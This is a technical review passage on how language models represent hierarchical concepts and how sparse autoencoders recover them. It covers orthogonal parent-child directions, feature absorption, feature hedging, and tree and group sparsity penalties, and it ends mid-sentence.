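There is some evidence that language models represent a specific concept roughly as the direction of a more general concept plus a nearly orthogonal difference, which would make nested concepts easier to recover. But most of this evidence comes from the output layer, and random vectors show some of the same structure. Researchers have tested the penalties' other assumptions less thoroughly, and one of them, that each concept has a single direction, fails for concepts such as days of the week.

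### The claim that a child adds an orthogonal direction

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made this claim in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* about the last step of a language model, which turns the final-layer activation $\ell$ into next-token probabilities. Each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $g(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(\ell^\top g(y))$. Adding a vector $v$ to $\ell$ therefore changes the log of the probability ratio of token $y_1$ to token $y_0$ by $v^\top(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$.

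A vector for "dog" should make dog words more likely without favoring one breed over another. The change must then be zero whenever both tokens are dog words, so all dog words have the same inner product with $v_{\text{dog}}$. The difference $v_{\text{corgi}}-v_{\text{dog}}$ separates corgis from other dogs, and adding $v_{\text{dog}}$ must leave that distinction alone. From this requirement Park and colleagues derive

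$$v_{\text{dog}}\perp v_{\text{corgi}}-v_{\text{dog}},\qquad \|v_{\text{corgi}}\|^2=\|v_{\text{dog}}\|^2+\|v_{\text{corgi}}-v_{\text{dog}}\|^2 .$$

The theorem covers any pair of concepts in which the child's words are a subset of the parent's. The vectors for a category's values, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a polytope. If the values are mutually exclusive and the model can vary their probabilities freely, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

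The measured differences were orthogonal to their parents only after whitening, a change of coordinates that centers the unembedding vectors and rescales them so that their covariance is the identity matrix.

### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by is-a relations. Park and colleagues took from it the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that each had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B. They fitted a vector to 70% of each concept's words by linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction that separates those words from the rest and gives them similar projections. They repeated the noun test on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

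The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0, where 1 means that a word has the concept and 0 means that it doesn't. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the concepts have directions, since a vector fitted to unrelated words would not generalize to new ones.

The evidence for orthogonality is weaker. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference vector (the child's vector minus the parent's) was close to 0 for true pairs and far from 0 when a random concept replaced the parent. But this cosine is $-0.71$ for any two orthogonal vectors of equal length, even if the concepts are unrelated, so the random-concept control shows only that the child's vector has some component along the parent's.

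They also computed the effect of adding the plant-to-animal direction to an activation. The addition changed the log-probability ratio between animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, and the ratio between reptile and mammal words by only $-0.06$. However, they calculated these effects on the same words they had used to fit the vectors.

### What random vectors can reproduce

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry (*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*). Words for joy clustered around zero on the "sadness" axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", gave similar orthogonality and simplices, as did random unembedding vectors from an untrained model.

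The reason is that whitening pushes token vectors apart. If the vocabulary is no larger than the number of dimensions, whitening can make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. Take any three such vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1 and represent their category by the average $m=(a+b+c)/3$. Then

$$(a-m)^\top m=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0,$$

whatever the words mean. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. Cosines between random vectors in that space have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

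The random vectors fail one control that Golechha and colleagues do not discuss. Park and colleagues had noticed that shuffled vectors gave orthogonality when the child's words were a subset of the parent's, so they fitted each concept to its own independent 70% sample of words. The cosines for the true pairs stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled pairs moved to around $-0.2$. This shift occurs because the two samples no longer match. If the tokens are orthonormal, each concept vector is the average of its sampled words, and the child has half of the parent's words, the expected inner products give a cosine of about $-0.24$. Real concepts avoid this effect because their words share a direction that hardly depends on which words are sampled.

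The control therefore confirms that the words of a concept have something in common. It provides weaker evidence about orthogonality, because linear discriminant analysis already favors a parent direction on which every kind of animal has a similar projection.

Even a genuine pattern need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, fitted an exponential decay to this relation and built word vectors from the fitted curve alone. These vectors approximately passed the parent–child test, as Gemma's did, but the test failed when the parents were shuffled.

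Their fitted curve also shows that near-orthogonality holds for categories, represented by averages over their words, but need not hold for the vectors of the category names. For a tree of seven words with "organism" at the root, the curve gives a cosine of about $-0.60$ between the vector of the word "organism" and the difference between "animal" and "organism". Replacing each word's vector with the average over its whole branch changes the cosine to $-0.02$.

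For a sparsity penalty, where the geometry comes from matters less than whether it exists in the activations being decomposed. Park and colleagues leave open whether it exists in the inner layers, where researchers usually train SAEs.

### Evidence from inner layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the inner layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and included names that span several tokens. They used a linear map to approximate how the model computes a parent's name from a child's activation, then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example training on Europe and testing on Asia.

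Accuracy in the table is the share of children for which the correct parent's direction had the largest inner product with the activation. Steering success is the share of children for which replacing one parent's direction with another's made the new parent more probable than the old one. The ranges cover the four models.

| Domain | Relation | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | part of | 0.70–0.77 | 0.55–0.65 |
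| Persons | is a | 0.85–0.92 | 0.25–0.69 |
| Organizations | is a | 0.90–0.98 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Organisms | is a | 0.75–0.90 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Research topics | topic within a field | 0.53–0.69 | 0.12–0.19 |

Shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy to below 0.02, so the maps captured individual parent–child pairs. In Qwen3 14B, the parents of organisms could be decoded 80% of the time, but steering worked only 12% of the time. An atom could therefore match a concept well without being a direction that the model uses.

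### One direction per concept

An atom can represent only how much of a concept is present, so one atom is not enough for a concept whose values vary along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found concepts arranged along curves and surfaces, called manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week lay on a loop, and colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface organized by hue and lightness. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects behavior.

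Suppose a concept lies on a circle in the plane of two orthonormal atoms, so its code is $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The lasso penalty is 1 when the point lies on an axis and 1.41 halfway between the axes, so it favors some values of the concept only because of the choice of axes. The group lasso penalty, with both atoms in one group, is 1 everywhere. This is a reason to use penalties that put several atoms in one group and allow dense codes inside it, as block-sparse autoencoders do. A tree penalty also works if one node contains both atoms. If codes must be non-negative, covering the circle takes at least three atoms.

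Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE, and none assigned a small, fixed set of atoms to each manifold. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Atoms could be grouped by manifold using statistics of which ones were active together, but not using their similarity, because the atoms for one manifold often pointed in unrelated directions.

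These results concern concepts with an order or a cycle, so they don't imply that "dog" needs several dimensions. The WordNet test on held-out words suggests that one direction is enough for many categories, at least at the output. Sakata and colleagues found that their maps worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, but each map covered all the parents at one level of a domain, so this range isn't the dimension of a single concept.

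### An active parent for every active child

The hierarchy rule has a firm basis for is-a relations, because every corgi is a dog. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) makes the rule an explicit premise of its SAE design. The orthogonality theorem is consistent with the rule, since it expresses the corgi vector as the dog vector plus a difference. But the fact that every corgi is a dog does not guarantee that a model represents the parent concept every time it processes the child.

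The decoding results only partly support the rule. The prompts asked for the parent and gave worked examples, which may have led the model to represent it. Some errors also skipped a level. For example, decoding correctly placed "dolphin" under cetaceans but then under fish instead of mammals.

Editing results are similarly mixed. In one success, Sakata and colleagues changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the city's region and continent changed to Northern Africa and Africa without further edits. Across the location edits in Llama 3.1 8B that should have changed all three levels, the country changed in 30% of cases and the continent in 63%. The continent therefore often changed when the country did not, which left the city assigned to one continent and to a country on another.

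There is less reason to expect the rule to hold for part-whole relations. A wheel is not a car, and a sentence about a wheel may have nothing to do with cars. The study's only part-whole domain was locations, which are unusually orderly because a city in Japan is also in Asia. Directions fitted in one domain steered poorly in the others, even when both were is-a domains, so the poor transfer doesn't show that models store part-whole relations differently.

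Hierarchies can also arise from context. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs on the small models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points during the models' training. They linked a broad feature to a narrow one when enough of the narrow feature's tokens also activated the broad one. In the smaller model, they classified 99.6% of 916 such links around 51 long-lived features as predictive rather than taxonomic, and 95.2% of 3,409 other links.

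The percentages probably make taxonomic links look rarer than they are. A link counted as taxonomic only if the two features shared at least four of their eight most strongly activating tokens. Features for "dog" and "corgi" could fail that test even though every corgi is a dog. The study also ignored features active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, which would exclude a concept as rare as "corgi". It trained each SAE for only 4,000 steps of 64 activations.

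One example is more convincing than the percentages. A broad feature responded to words that open a sentence, such as "Although" and "However". The features below it included ones for hashtags, text with slashes and paragraph boundaries, and only three of the broader ones among them were real specializations of it.

A penalty cannot distinguish these cases, because it depends only on which coefficients are nonzero. A tree penalty would suit both the hierarchy under "However" and a hierarchy of animals. But for part-whole relations, it could falsely add the concept "car" to a token about a wheel.

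### One parent per concept

WordNet itself violates this assumption, since some concepts have several parents. Park and colleagues used only one parent for each of these concepts. Nava and Wyart converted the hierarchy to a tree by choosing parents that maximized depth, and removed words with several meanings. Sakata and colleagues used datasets in which each concept already had one parent. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence about how models represent a concept like "penguin".

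The orthogonality theorem does make a prediction, because it applies to each parent separately. Suppose the vectors for "bird" and "swimmer" have length 1 and inner product $c$. The penguin vector must have inner product 1 with both, so the part of it that lies in their plane is

$$\frac{v_{\text{bird}}+v_{\text{swimmer}}}{1+c}.$$

Both parents appear with the same positive coefficient, as the all-parents rule requires. This favors the overlapping or latent penalty with the DAG groups. A tree that kept only "bird" as a parent would have to store the difference $v_{\text{penguin}}-v_{\text{bird}}$ as the penguin atom, and this atom would be correlated with the swimmer vector, with inner product $1-c$.

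The prediction does not cover words with several meanings, such as "court", so the any-parent rule has no comparable geometric support.

### Low correlation among atoms

Unrelated concepts probably meet this requirement. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derived conditions under which a model represents unrelated concepts by nearly orthogonal vectors, but warned that these conditions can fail in practice. A layer also has enough room for many such vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses nearly orthogonal random directions to prove that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

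In a typical case, random correlations between atoms would be small enough for the lasso to identify the active atoms. With 100 active atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the irrepresentability test value of an inactive atom has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx0.16$. The largest of a million such values is about five standard deviations, or 0.8, which is below the limit of 1. Near-orthogonality therefore helps recovery, although it weakens the evidence for hierarchical geometry.

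Park and colleagues warn that vectors for related concepts, such as animal, mammal and bird, are "strongly co-linear" and may be difficult to separate. They suggest storing "animal" and the differences from it instead, which would remove the correlation between parent and child. Reconstruction would then require the hierarchy rule, because the difference for "mammal" has no animal component.

This remedy allows siblings to correlate. If a parent is the average of $k$ equally large and equally spaced children, the children's differences from it sum to zero and have pairwise cosines of $-1/(k-1)$, which is $-1$ for two children and $-0.11$ for ten. Negative correlations between siblings do little harm when codes are non-negative and only one sibling is active, but positive correlations, such as those between similar breeds, can cause false atoms. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and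 colleagues, 2025) tested existing SAEs on synthetic trees whose siblings correlated while different levels stayed orthogonal, and found that the SAEs did not recover this structure faithfully.

The change of coordinates is a further obstacle. All the penalties discussed so far use the ordinary squared error, but the measured orthogonality needs whitened coordinates. If $e$ is the reconstruction error at the final layer and $\gamma(y)$ the original unembedding vector of token $y$, moving to those coordinates replaces $\|e\|_2^2$ by

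$$e^\top\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)\,e=\operatorname{Var}_y\!\big(\gamma(y)^\top e\big).$$

This is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the error in the next-token scores. One could therefore use the better geometry at the final layer by weighting the squared error this way. No equivalent choice is known for inner layers.

### Similar strength across depth

The plain tree penalty shrinks deep coefficients the most, so it works best if specific concepts have small coefficients. Nava and Wyart's theory might seem to support this condition, because broad distinctions account for more of the variation between words than fine ones do. In the tree of seven organisms, their fitted curve gives the main plant–animal direction a total squared size of 2.7 over all the words, compared with 1.8 for the bird–fish direction.

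The comparison is misleading for a code because the broad distinction involves more words. For the word "bird", the coordinate is about 0.64 on the plant–animal direction and 0.95 on the bird–fish direction, so the specific component is larger, as in the earlier example where the tree penalty nearly removed the corgi. The Pythagorean relation from the orthogonality theorem makes deeper concept vectors longer in total but doesn't limit the size of each added difference, so it doesn't determine which component is larger.

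The calculation is for word vectors, and nobody has shown that coefficients in a model's inner layers follow the same pattern. Still, the calculation is a reason to prefer the latent penalty or the reweighted tree penalty, which treat depths in the hierarchy more evenly, unless measured coefficients fall with depth.

### Noise unrelated to the concepts

This assumption is the least plausible. The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that SAE reconstruction errors are parts of the activation that the features miss. Bhalla and colleagues analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, but that could still leave almost 15% in the error.

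Suppose the dictionary has atoms for "animal" and "dog" but none for "corgi". The error on every token about a corgi then includes the missing corgi direction. If an atom for a similar breed has an inner product of 0.3 with that direction, it receives a false input of 0.3 times the corgi direction's coefficient. This happens on every corgi token, so averaging over more data cannot remove the error.

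Curved concepts cause the same problem. If each point on a circle is represented by only one of seven evenly spaced atoms, the error is zero at each atom and rises to 43% of the point's length halfway between neighboring atoms, so the error depends on the concept's value.

None of the three penalties avoids this, because each would treat a repeated error as signal once it exceeds the threshold. A tree penalty may limit the damage by requiring a false breed to have an active parent, but "dog" is already active on a token about a corgi. The group weights that assume independent noise of equal variance are also no longer justified, and one would have to estimate the typical error of each group from the activations.

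## Feature absorption and what a tree penalty changes when the dictionary is learned

The recovery guarantees discussed so far mostly assume a known dictionary. When the dictionary is also learned, training can lower the penalty through feature absorption, in which a child's atom incorporates its parent's direction. A tree penalty is higher for complete absorption than for the correct dictionary, but partial absorption still lowers it. The tree penalty also gives no protection against absorption if training can place the merged atom outside the parent's branch.

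### Absorption in a spelling task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified the problem with a spelling task and named it. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined the activation on the token "dog". For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a label from the activation. They then searched published SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for the atoms that best matched these probes. None of the SAEs identified first letters as accurately as the probes.

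In one case, an atom in a layer-3 SAE responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", although the probe classified that word correctly. An atom for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S atom's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" atom greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S. Removing only the part of the atom outside the S direction had no significant effect.

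To measure how common this was, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly while all the letter's main atoms were inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other atom, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every language model SAE they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The measure undercounts absorption because it misses cases in which several atoms share the letter's direction or the main atom is only weakly active.

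Experiments on synthetic data showed that nesting alone can cause absorption. An SAE with four atoms recovered four orthogonal features when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE merged the parent's direction into the child's atom, and the parent's atom stayed inactive whenever the child was present. The SAE still recovered the other two features.

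### Why merging lowers the penalty

Let $p$ and $r$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction for "dog" and $r$ is the direction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A token about a dog of no particular breed has activation $p$, and a token about a corgi has activation $p+r$. Suppose $\lambda$ is small enough that reconstruction is almost perfect, so dictionaries differ only in their penalties.

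With the atoms $p$ and $r$, a corgi token has two coefficients of 1 and a lasso penalty of 2. If training replaces $r$ with the merged atom $m=(p+r)/\sqrt2$, then $m$ alone represents the token, with a coefficient and penalty of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Other dogs still have a penalty of 1 because $p$ stays in the dictionary. The merged dictionary has the lower average penalty if the data contain any corgis.

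Training can also get there gradually. If the child's atom points along $r+\delta p$, the corgi token has the code $(1-\delta,\ \sqrt{1+\delta^2})$ and the lasso penalty

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$. For small $\delta$, the parent's coefficient falls by $\delta$, while the child's rises by only about $\delta^2/2$. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the child's atom, in which case the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

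This also holds when the directions aren't orthogonal. If they have cosine $c$, a small $\delta$ changes the penalty by about $-(1-c)\delta$, which is negative unless the directions are identical. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that if one feature is active only when another is, the two cannot both appear in an optimal L1 dictionary unless their directions coincide.

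Dorrell's findings on a real SAE are consistent with this result. Among 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, no pair violated the optimality condition on the training text. Some pairs did violate it when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code, and these pairs tended to be nested. The lack of strictly nested features in an L1 dictionary is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks nested concepts.

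Absorption becomes partial when the parent's strength varies. In a second synthetic experiment by Chanin and colleagues, a token with both features at strength 1 had a child coefficient of 1.27 and a parent coefficient of 0.22, which match the formula above with $\delta\approx0.78$. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its atom became inactive. Absorption also persisted when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. Tokens with both features then had a child coefficient of 1.05 and a parent coefficient of 0.67, or $\delta\approx0.33$.

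### The same comparison with a tree penalty

Chanin and colleagues suggested the group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding as possible remedies, and the corgi example shows how far these can help. With unit weights, the tree penalty for a parent coefficient $a_1$ and a child coefficient $a_2$ is $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}+|a_2|$. The correct dictionary gives the code $(1,1)$ and a penalty of $\sqrt2+1\approx2.41$. If the merged atom takes the child's place in the tree, the code is $(0,\sqrt2)$ and the penalty is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$. Complete merging now has the higher penalty, because the child's coefficient appears in both terms.

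With weights 1 for {dog} and $\sqrt2$ for {dog, corgi}, the latent penalty is 2 for both dictionaries when the corgi component has strength $s=1$. When $s<1$, the penalty is lower for the correct dictionary, at $1+s$, than for the merged one, at $\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}$.

Neither penalty removes the incentive for partial merging, though:

| Penalty on a corgi token | Correct atoms | Best partly merged atom | Fully merged, in the child's place | Fully merged, at a free root |
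|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 2 | none, since full merging is best | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Tree, unit weights | 2.41 | 2.30 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Latent, weights 1 and $\sqrt2$ | 2 | 1.73 | 2 | 1.41 |

The tree penalty is lowest near $\delta=0.31$, where the child's atom has a cosine of 0.30 with the parent and the parent's coefficient on corgis drops from 1 to 0.69. The latent penalty is lowest at $\delta=0.5$, where the cosine is 0.45 and the parent's coefficient is 0.5. Both minima show soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but too weakly.

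Any smooth penalty that increases with the parent's coefficient has this problem, because a small tilt of the child's atom toward the parent's always reduces the parent's coefficient more than it increases the child's. The tilt stops when the cosine between the two atoms equals the penalty's derivative with respect to the parent's coefficient divided by its derivative with respect to the child's. These derivatives are equal for the lasso, so the tilt stops only when the atoms merge completely.

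A heavier weight on the child's own group reduces the tilt. Tripling that weight lowers the cosine from 0.30 to about 0.17, but it also triples the first shrinkage step for the corgi coefficient, which the tree penalty already shrinks too much.

Counting active groups instead of measuring their norms would remove the reward for both partial and full merging. But the correct code and the merged code each activate two groups, so the penalty would be the same for both and wouldn't favor the correct dictionary.

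### Moving the merged atom out of the branch

The last column of the table applies when the tree has a free root, a position with no parent and no useful atom. If the merged corgi atom moves there, it belongs to only one group, so the penalty is 1.41 again. "Corgi" and "dog" are then unrelated in the learned dictionary, even though every code obeys the hierarchy rule.

Changing the weights doesn't help. If the groups that start at "dog" and at the free root have the same weight, using the free root saves exactly the weight of the child's own group. A larger child weight would reduce partial merging, but it also increases this saving. For the latent penalty, the saving disappears only when both groups have weight 1, and then the penalty no longer encodes the hierarchy.

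A tree with a single root has the same weakness at lower levels. If "dog" is one level below the root, the merged atom can take an unused position beside it and again avoid one group's penalty. Trained SAEs often have many inactive atoms, so unused positions may be common.

With enough free roots, the best dictionary under a tree penalty is completely flat, with one root atom for each distinct direction in the data. Each node's group norm is at least as large as the node's own coefficient, so the tree penalty with unit weights is at least as large as the lasso penalty. For atoms of length 1, the lasso penalty is at least the length of the activation. A root atom that points along the activation reaches this minimum. Dorrell shows that very wide L1 dictionaries also have an optimal solution with one atom per distinct direction.

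Even without a vacant place, training can swap the two atoms, putting $m$ in the parent's place and $p$ in the child's. The penalty is then 1.41 for corgi tokens and 2, instead of 1, for other dogs. The average penalty is lower than with the partly merged dictionary if corgis make up more than about 53% of dog tokens. No breed is that common, but a concept with one dominant child could end up below that child in the tree.

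A tree penalty therefore prevents complete absorption only if the tree is full and no child dominates its parent. Keeping the hierarchy requires both a penalty on the coefficients and some control over which positions in the tree training can use.

### Children that collapse onto their parent

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for almost the reverse problem, in which the dictionary keeps the parent's direction but loses the differences between its children. They ask when this is more efficient than keeping an atom for each child.

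In their model, each child has the direction $u_i=v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, the $r_i$ are orthogonal differences of length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of these differences. If $k$ children are active, the activation is $kv+\alpha\sum r_i$. The objective adds $\lambda$ for each active atom to the squared error. Using one atom per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$. Using only $v$ costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

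$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With one active child, using the parent alone never lowers the penalty. This kind of collapse therefore requires several siblings to be present in one activation, which is unlikely for dog breeds but more plausible for topics that appear together.

The alternative with one atom per child is already absorbed in the usual sense, because every child atom contains the parent's direction. The formula therefore compares two solutions that both lose the hierarchy. The correct dictionary, with $v$ and the differences as separate atoms, reconstructs the activation perfectly but has a penalty of $\lambda(k+1)$. This is always $\lambda$ more than the penalty for the child atoms, so a plain count of active atoms never favors the correct dictionary.

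The evidence for the threshold is mixed. The threshold agreed with the simulated transition to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this test calculated the loss of each of the two strategies without training anything. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the threshold was approximately right in 12 of 16 settings.

They then studied SAEs for Pythia-160M using families of related nouns from WordNet. Their preregistered test required a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower between the estimated threshold and the degree of collapse, but they found $+0.41$. They attributed this failure to differences in family size and developed a new measure that compares how well the dictionary's atoms match the parent's direction and the children's directions. On new families, this measure gave correlations of $-0.61$ at layer 6 and $-0.91$ at layer 11, and random groups of siblings did not reproduce them.

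The second test is better evidence that SAE dictionaries reflect word families than that the threshold is correct. The estimate uses family size in place of the number of active children, and the correlations control for family size, so the remaining variation comes mainly from how much siblings differ. The parent's direction would probably be less dominant in more varied families even if the formula were wrong.

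### Hedging when the dictionary is too small

Absorption happens when parent and child both have atoms. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes the case where only one of them does. An atom that should represent only the parent then includes some of the child's direction, because this reduces reconstruction error.

Suppose 30% of tokens have the activation $p$, 10% have $p+r$, and the rest are zero. If there is only one atom, without a bias or a sparsity penalty, the error is smallest when the atom is the leading eigenvector of the average of $xx^\top$,

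$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

That eigenvector points along $p+0.30\,r$. The atom represents corgis slightly better and other dogs slightly worse than $p$ would, and the total error is lower. Chanin and colleagues found a child component about a quarter as large as the parent's in a trained SAE with one atom, where the child accompanied the parent 20% of the time. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the child component, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't activate the atom on any extra tokens.

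Hedging also affects features that are correlated but not nested. If two features are negatively correlated, the atom for one includes a negative amount of the other. With enough atoms, the SAE learned correlated features correctly, but nested features caused absorption.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 atoms to an existing SAE and continued training. They compared it with a copy trained the same way without new atoms, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the new directions, beyond what random directions would explain. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but still present at 65,536. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so no width avoids both problems. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

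A tree penalty does not prevent hedging, since a missing child has no coefficient to penalize. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary with an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador" must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog atom, even if the dog and labrador directions are orthogonal. Restricting the number of positions in the tree helps against the free-root escape, but could cause hedging if the tree is too small. If "dog" has ten child positions for a hundred breeds, the existing atoms must account for the other ninety.

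Zhang and colleagues argue that hedging can't explain their results because their atoms' encoder and decoder directions were closely aligned, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so close alignment doesn't rule it out. Misalignment is a sign of absorption, in which the parent's encoder learns not to respond to the child while the parent's atom stays the same.

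### What theory guarantees about learned dictionaries

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that, under suitable conditions, the L1 objective of ordinary sparse coding has a local minimum near the true dictionary with high probability. The result allows for noise, some outliers and more atoms than dimensions. It does not show that this is the best minimum or that training will find it.

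Two of its conditions are far from what SAEs can satisfy:

- The number of training examples must be on the order of $dp^3$. For 16,384 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this is about $1.8\times10^{16}$ if the unstated constant is one. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations.
- For any atom, the absolute inner products with any $k$ others must add up to at most $\tfrac14$. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute inner product of about 0.012, so a hundred of them already add up to about 1.2.

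These conditions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Other guarantees need fewer examples but allow fewer active atoms. For example, one that Gribonval and colleagues list needs on the order of $p\log(dp)$ examples and allows at most about $d^{1/5}$ active atoms, which is roughly five for this layer, again ignoring constants.

Nested concepts violate a more basic assumption. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that the classical results apply when the codes are exactly sparse and their supports are well spread, and features that occur together break the second condition. For correlated supports in general, Levine poses the open problem of when every optimal dictionary contains the true directions and when it merges some of them. For two strictly nested features, the calculation above shows that the lasso merges them.

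None of the recovery results in Gribonval and colleagues' comparison uses a group or tree penalty. A theorem for the tree penalty would have to rule out free positions. It also could not guarantee exact recovery for data like the corgi example, because a slightly tilted child atom always gives a lower objective value there than the correct one.

*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) gives a more general result about how much data is enough. It bounds the difference between a dictionary's average objective on $n$ training examples and its expected value on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ and holds for all permitted dictionaries at once. It covers a broad class of penalties, including the tree and latent penalties, which qualify because they are norms.

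This result concerns the value of the objective, not the atoms. If the merged dictionary has the lower expected objective, collecting more activations only makes it more certain that the merged dictionary also has the lower objective on the sampled data, so it cannot fix absorption.

### What the learned encoder adds

The comparisons so far have assumed that each activation gets its best code. An SAE's one-pass encoder doesn't always find that code, but it does in the corgi example. For the absorbed dictionary, an encoder with weights $p-\delta r$ for the parent's atom and $r$ for the child's gives the right coefficients, up to the scale of the child's atom. The encoder's simplicity therefore doesn't prevent absorption.

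Absorption makes a child's encoder weights point in a different direction from its atom. In the example, the child's encoder weights are orthogonal to $p$, although its atom contains $p$. *Tree SAE* derives approximately the same relation for its own architecture. It concludes that a child's encoder weights don't give the true direction of the child concept, so they can't be used to tell correct parent–child pairs from incorrect ones.

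Encoding is harder when active atoms are correlated. Chaudhry and colleagues bound how strongly the lasso code can react to small changes in the activation. The bound grows as the smallest eigenvalue of $D_J^\top D_J$ falls, where $J$ is the set of active atoms. For a parent and child with cosine $c$, that eigenvalue is $1-c$. It is 1 for the correct atoms in the example and 0.70 for the partly merged atom that the tree penalty favors, so the tilt makes the code somewhat less stable and harder for a single layer to approximate.

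Results about optimal dictionaries also may not apply to trained ones, since training may not reach the optimum. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the SAE training loss, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. This explains how training could get stuck in absorption, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

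*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 runs of L1 SAEs trained on 256 synthetic features in 64 dimensions, with varying numbers of nested pairs. None recovered the full dictionary or produced an atom that met the definition of a merged pair. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training method gave the same result, although a third of them had too few atoms for full recovery. In the original 200 runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the fraction of active atoms was 10 to 28 times that in the true codes, and most true features had no close match.

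The number of nested pairs made little difference, so nesting was not the main obstacle. The setting was also difficult because about eight features were active at a time without nesting. For that many features, $k\log(p/k)$ is about 28, or 55 with the constant of two from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, and 55 is close to the 64 dimensions available. The two-feature theory predicts that SAEs merge nested pairs, but these SAEs did not. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the limited data or the course of training was the reason.

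## Autoencoders with a fixed group or tree structure

Researchers have built groups and hierarchies into autoencoders, but mostly without the convex penalties described so far. They usually select a fixed number of groups, train parts of the dictionary to work alone, or run child atoms only when their parent is active. Several of these designs reduce feature absorption in language models. Only one guarantees that the hierarchy rule holds, and its hierarchy has two levels. Two searches of arXiv found no paper that applies the latent or tree-structured group lasso to language model activations.

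In all these designs, the researcher fixes the groups or levels before training. *Tree SAE* and HSAE (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, *From Atoms to Trees*, 2026) instead learn the parent-child links.

### Lighter penalties for some atoms

The simplest change is to penalize some atoms less than others. Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the atoms into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next:

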